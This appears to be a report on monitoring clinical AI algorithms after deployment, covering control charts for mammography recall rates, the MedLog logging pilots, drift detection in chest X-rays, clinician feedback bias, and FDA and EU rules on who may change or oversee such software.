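| The model ranks a new kind of case badly | Fine-tune on new and old cases | Which cases must not get worse |
| The definition of the disease has changed | Relabel the test cases, then move the cut-off or retrain | Whether old records contain enough to apply the new definition |
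| The hospital has started using the model on other patients | Limit it to the original group until tests are complete | Whether the benefit justifies the extra work |
| Treatment after alerts has changed the outcomes | Leave the model alone and find a comparison group | Which treatments the alerts prompted |
| The cause is unknown and patients may be at risk | Suspend the algorithm | How to do the work safely without it |

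## Monitoring an algorithm in use and approving changes to it

Hospital staff can detect problems with an algorithm by monitoring the data going into it, the scores coming out, clinicians' disagreement with it, and its accuracy against patients' later outcomes. The signals that appear sooner give weaker evidence of harm than those that take longer to collect.

| Signal | When it appears | What it misses |
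|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs, such as missing values or brighter images | Within hours for a missing value, but only after thousands of images for a subtle change | New disease definitions, and whether the change affects accuracy |
| Changed outputs, such as more high scores | Within days or weeks | Errors that leave the overall spread of scores the same |
| Disagreement with clinicians | Within days, if clinicians record it | Mistakes that clinicians share or accept |
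| Accuracy against later outcomes | After days for a transfer to intensive care, after years for interval cancers | Recent faults, and harm that treatment has hidden |

### How quickly a screening programme would notice

Suppose a programme screens 1,000 women a month and normally recalls 5% of them. The monthly rate varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points (the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000). Control charts, a standard tool for monitoring factory production, usually set limits three standard deviations above and below the average. Here the limits are about 3% and 7%, and a stable programme would stay between them in all but about 3 months in 1,000. If an upgrade raised the recall rate to 15%, the programme would recall about 150 women in the first month, far above the upper limit of about 70.

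A drop in the share of women flagged deserves the same attention as a rise. In the hypothetical upgrade that lowered every score by 0.7, it fell from about 5.5% to 1.3%. That would also cross a limit in the first month, long before anyone could count the missed cancers.

Smaller changes take longer to notice. If the recall rate rose from 5% to 6%, the monthly figure would exceed the upper limit only about one month in 12. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects such changes sooner by adding up small excesses. Each month, the programme takes the number of recalls, subtracts the expected 50 and an allowance of 5, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. At 60 recalls a month, the total grows by about 5 a month. With a warning level of 25, the programme would typically notice the change after about six months instead of a year.

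Sensitivity is much harder to monitor, because the same programme has only about six cancers a month. If the software's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss an average of 1.2 cancers a month instead of 0.6, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a standard statistical test, the programme would need about 85 cancers, or 14 months of screening. If it also had to wait two years for interval cancers to appear, detection would take more than three years.

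If radiologists still read every mammogram, a screening programme can learn within weeks about some of the cancers the software misses, because the radiologists find them. It loses this early warning if the software clears mammograms without a radiologist reading them.

### What the MedLog pilots found

To monitor any of these signals, a hospital needs a record of what the algorithm did. Noori and colleagues, who described the new blood test kit at Clalit, propose a standard log called MedLog. Every time a model runs, MedLog creates a record with nine fields: technical details such as the time, the model and its version, who or what started it, the patient, the inputs, any intermediate steps, the output, the outcome, and feedback from users. Outcomes and feedback can be added weeks later. The team tested the log at four sites:

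| Site | What the model did | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warned of circulatory or respiratory failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicted the worsening of tetanus from wearable sensors | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answered questions about patients' records for a report on sepsis care | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicted missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

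During the 114-day Bern pilot, clinicians complained that the warning system, BEACON, sounded too often just after patients arrived. In the logs, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission. These early alarms were about as common among patients who stayed stable as among those who later deteriorated, so they were little help in telling the two groups apart. The hospital stopped sending doctors alarms during that hour, when doctors are usually watching the patient closely anyway.

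The logs also showed a fault that staff could not see. BEACON uses the latest result for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors order tests when they are worried, so the model had apparently learned to associate a lack of recent tests with lower risk. A nurse who saw the score fall could have thought the patient was improving.

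Part of the fall may be justified, because patients whom doctors test every two hours are usually sicker than those they test once a day. But a score of 0.01 would not warn anyone about a patient who was going to deteriorate. BEACON's developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found it minor. However, their analysis left out the times when a blood pressure or lactate measurement was missing, which is when the data are most likely to be out of date.

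BEACON may also influence its own inputs. Staff ordered a lactate test in 74% of the four-hour periods after a circulatory alarm, compared with 60% of the control periods. The alarm may have prompted the test, or the doctor and the software may have detected the same deterioration independently.

The Bern team also used a CUSUM to monitor the difference in AUC between men and women. In early February 2026, the difference for circulatory failure reached 0.311 in one 18-day period, and the running total briefly passed its warning level (0.231 against 0.225). Noori and colleagues think small numbers probably caused the spike. The pilot included only 64 women, about 10 per 18-day period. A hospital that divides its patients into many small groups can expect false alarms.

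Averages over many predictions can have the opposite problem and hide a real fault. In New York, 58.5% of patients missed their evening appointments, while the model predicted 31.7%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so the error hardly affected the overall figures.

### Detecting changes in images and missing data

Checking whether images have changed is harder than counting alarms. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 arrived at a three-site hospital system in Ontario. They summarized the images in two ways, using a short list of numbers that a neural network computed from each image and the outputs of a model for detecting 14 abnormalities. They then used a statistical test to compare recent X-rays with older ones.

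The model's average AUC hardly changed during the first wave of COVID-19, but the test that combined both summaries detected the change in the data after a delay. A new disease can leave a model's measured accuracy intact because the AUC covers only the abnormalities the model already looks for. An alert about changed data is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate.

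The researchers also tested artificial changes in the mix of patients. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in those aged 65 or over only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. The test detected a 40% increase in male patients with 4,000 images, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A large provider takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a small one may need months.

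Testing the model's outputs alone was nearly as sensitive as the combined test. This helps hospitals because outputs are much easier to store and analyse than images. But a hospital that tested weekly at the usual 5% significance level would expect two or three false alarms a year.

Missing data can give an earlier warning. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four algorithms in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table compares their performance in tests before deployment with their performance from the seventh month of use.

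| What the algorithm predicted | Delay before the outcome was available | AUC, before and after | Calibration slope, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1 to 3 days | 0.82, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3 to 14 days | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 2 to 8 weeks | 0.84, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.85 |
| A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 7 to 30 days | 0.86, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.89 |

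Calibration usually worsened first. In the first six months, the AUC of the intensive care model fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed the problem late. Over time, recent vital signs, laboratory results and nursing notes were also more often unavailable when the first two models ran. These gaps appeared before or alongside the loss of calibration and were more closely associated with it than changes in patients' demographics were.

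Kopanitsa's study doesn't prove that the missing data caused the decline, because two things that both worsen over time will be correlated even if neither affects the other. The first two algorithms also prompted staff to act, which may have changed the outcomes. Still, counting missing inputs is easy and doesn't require outcome data, so a hospital has little reason not to do it.

### Interpreting clinicians' disagreement

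Clinicians' ratings are also available quickly, but they are a poor estimate of accuracy. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs imaging algorithms inside hospitals. Over 13 weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians rated 14.9% of the reports it returned, and 78.1% of their 638 ratings were positive. Clinicians more often reviewed cases that the system had flagged or that they disagreed with, so the share of positive ratings can't be taken as the share of correct reports.

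Suppose software gets 900 of 1,000 reports right, and clinicians rate a tenth of the correct reports and half of the wrong ones. That would produce 90 positive ratings and 50 negative ones, so only 64% of the ratings would be positive even though the software is right 90% of the time. A hospital can avoid this bias by asking clinicians to rate a random sample of reports.

Clinicians may also reject alerts that turn out to be right. In one tetanus patient in the Ho Chi Minh City pilot, they dismissed or doubted five alerts in the six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. Another 20 alerts were false alarms.

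Automation bias creates the opposite problem. If radiologists overlook cancers that the software misses, they will seem to agree with its results even as it gets worse. In the two systems that recorded how often staff overrode or acknowledged alerts, Kopanitsa found no clear link between those rates and loss of calibration. A stable override rate is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm is still working well.

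### Whether anyone keeps watching

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after deployment.

Yesil doesn't say who wrote the review or which journal published it, so readers can't check how the review chose its studies or what it counted as a formal mechanism. A hospital may also have oversight that its published study does not mention. The review is therefore weak support for Yesil's claim that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live".

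Other evidence also suggests that monitoring is patchy. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports a survey in which about a quarter of hospitals were using FDA-cleared AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. Practice may have improved since then. In a more recent survey by ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, 31% of 124 respondents had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% did not know whether they had encountered such an output, although most respondents were responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. The sample was small and may not be typical, but this uncertainty would be expected if hospitals did not keep usable records.

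Hospitals also have little evidence to help them choose a monitoring method. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on specific methods as sparse and varied.

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that each algorithm have a named clinical owner and an oversight group. Before deployment, the group would approve what staff will measure, how often they will review it and how they will report incidents. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, who leads ECRI, urges buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. If nobody has that authority, a hospital that detects a jump in recalls in the first month may still be using the software two months later.

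### What a manufacturer may change

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs the FDA to review a significant change to an authorised device. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer get approval for specified changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance issued in August of that year, recommends that a plan have three parts:

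1. **A description of the modifications**, which lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device must achieve.
2. **A modification protocol**, which explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change.
3. **An impact assessment**, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol will limit the risks.

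Suppose a company that makes mammography software wants to set a new threshold whenever a scanner manufacturer updates its image processing. The plan would list this change. Its protocol might require the software, at the new threshold, to reach a sensitivity of at least 88% and a specificity of at least 90% on 200 cancers and 2,000 normal mammograms from at least three hospitals. The impact assessment would cover risks such as a hospital applying the new threshold to the wrong machine. If the new threshold passed the test, the company could release it without another submission.

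If the sensitivity came out at 86%, the manufacturer could not make the change under the plan, even though the plan lists it. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on an earlier version of the guidance, explains that the manufacturer must both follow the plan's methods and meet its performance criteria. Otherwise the manufacturer has to decide under the ordinary rules whether the change needs a new submission, and in most cases it will. The same applies to a change that the plan does not list, such as using the software to detect a different disease.

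PCCPs are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. They should help manufacturers respond faster to problems like the one in Aberdeen. But the tests in a plan may not include a particular hospital's machines or patients, so the hospital still needs to test a new version on its own cases. It also needs to know which version it is running. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that hospitals keep their own record of versions, because they remain responsible for authorising the software locally even when the vendor supplies the updates.

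### What a hospital may change

A PCCP belongs to the manufacturer and gives a hospital no authority to change the product. If the manufacturer provides an adjustable threshold, the hospital can set it within the permitted range as part of normal use. If it doesn't, changing the threshold inside the software modifies the device, and the hospital should first ask the manufacturer whether the licence and the FDA's authorisation allow it.

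A hospital that receives scores, rather than only "positive" or "negative", has more freedom to change its own rules without altering the software, such as the rule for which mammograms get a second radiologist. But the new rule must stay within the product's authorised use. If the FDA authorised software to help radiologists read mammograms, a hospital could not assume that the authorisation also covered clearing mammograms that no radiologist had read.

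| Change | Who normally decides |
|---|---|
| Suspend the algorithm | The hospital |
| Limit it to certain patients or machines | The hospital, within the authorised use |
| Choose among the thresholds that the product offers | The hospital's clinical leaders |
| Change a built-in threshold or retrain the model | The manufacturer, under a PCCP or a new submission if the change is significant |
| Use it for a new disease or without a clinician | The manufacturer applies and the FDA decides |

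Models that hospitals build for themselves fit these rules less well. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, for Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. The framework would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require both manufacturers and hospitals to support human oversight of high-risk AI. AI is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Manufacturers will have to design these products so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Hospitals will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary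 competence, training and authority. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk product will take on the manufacturer's duties.

These duties do not guarantee that anyone will notice a missed cancer, and in December 2026 they did not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

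### Generative AI

Software that writes text is harder to monitor because text can't be plotted on a control chart. Noori and colleagues cite the FDA's view that clinicians cannot feasibly oversee every output of generative systems. In San Diego, they measured how consistently a language model answered the same question about the same patient. The answers agreed 95.4% of the time overall, but only 86.4% when the model had to identify an infection from clinical notes. Measuring consistency shows where a model is unreliable, but it can miss errors that the model repeats.

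On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper imposes no new requirements. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper's approach would assess a device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A program that drafts a report for a radiologist to edit would rank low on independence, while one that orders treatment itself would rank high.

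The Chamber, a business lobby whose members include device manufacturers, supports this approach but wants the FDA to exclude software that does not legally count as a medical device. The approach is sensible, but software can act more independently than its classification suggests, for example when a radiologist approves hundreds of drafts without reading them closely.

### Can small hospitals do this work?

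Monitoring algorithms is hard for small hospitals because they have fewer patients, and many have no data scientists. *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that even well-resourced academic centres have trouble finding and managing problems with their models. At some centres, one person decides whether to deploy a model, without consistent requirements for evaluating it.

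Free software reduces the cost of monitoring but does not remove all of the work. PACS-AI is open source, records each model's inputs, outputs and version, and can run new models in silent mode. But Kadoury and colleagues found running it day to day harder than working on the models. Each site needs its own connection to the hospital's image archive and a computer with powerful graphics processors. Six institutions have installed it, and four of them mainly use it to analyse past cases. All six are universities or major hospitals, so their experience is weak evidence that a small hospital could run it.

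However, a small hospital can do some monitoring, such as counting recalls, with only a spreadsheet. A unit that screens 200 women a month and recalls 5% would have control limits of about 0.4% and 9.6%. If its recall rate jumped to 15%, the unit would have a 98% chance of noticing in the first month. A fall to 1.3% would probably take about three months of pooled results to detect, so testing before each upgrade is more important.

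Such a unit sees too few cancers to measure sensitivity in a practical time. At about 1.2 a month, it would need nearly six years to collect the 85 required to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. Twenty similar units could together collect that many in less than four months if they all used the same version of the algorithm on comparable equipment. They would still have to wait for interval cancers to be diagnosed before they could calculate sensitivity.

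But pooled results can hide a problem at one hospital. If one of the 20 units had a recall rate of 15% and the rest 5%, the combined rate would be 5.5%, still within its limits of 4% to 6%. It is therefore best for each hospital to monitor its own inputs and outputs, and for a shared service to collect outcomes and compare hospitals.

Shared services would also rely less on individual clinicians. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes law professor W. Nicholson Price II's argument that current oversight depends too heavily on clinicians to review each recommendation. A radiologist who sees one missed cancer cannot tell whether it is part of a pattern across 20 hospitals.

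The United States has begun to build a national service to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract for this work. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that participating hospitals will provide 12 months of data for public dashboards and independent evaluations. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so the dashboards are unlikely to be useful soon. Hospitals that volunteer may also be better organised than average, which could make the devices look safer than they are elsewhere. ECRI is separately expanding a network through which hospitals report problems with AI. These reports can reveal new kinds of error, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate unless someone also counts the cases in which the software was right.

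Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, makes a cheaper proposal, which is to study only devices for which there is objective reason to suspect inconsistent outputs. Coleman notes that the FDA can order manufacturers to collect data on devices already in use, but that it has described its authority as limited and lacks the resources to expand this work much. Targeting would save money, but someone has to find the inconsistency first. In Aberdeen, researchers found it only when they plotted each machine's recall rate by month.
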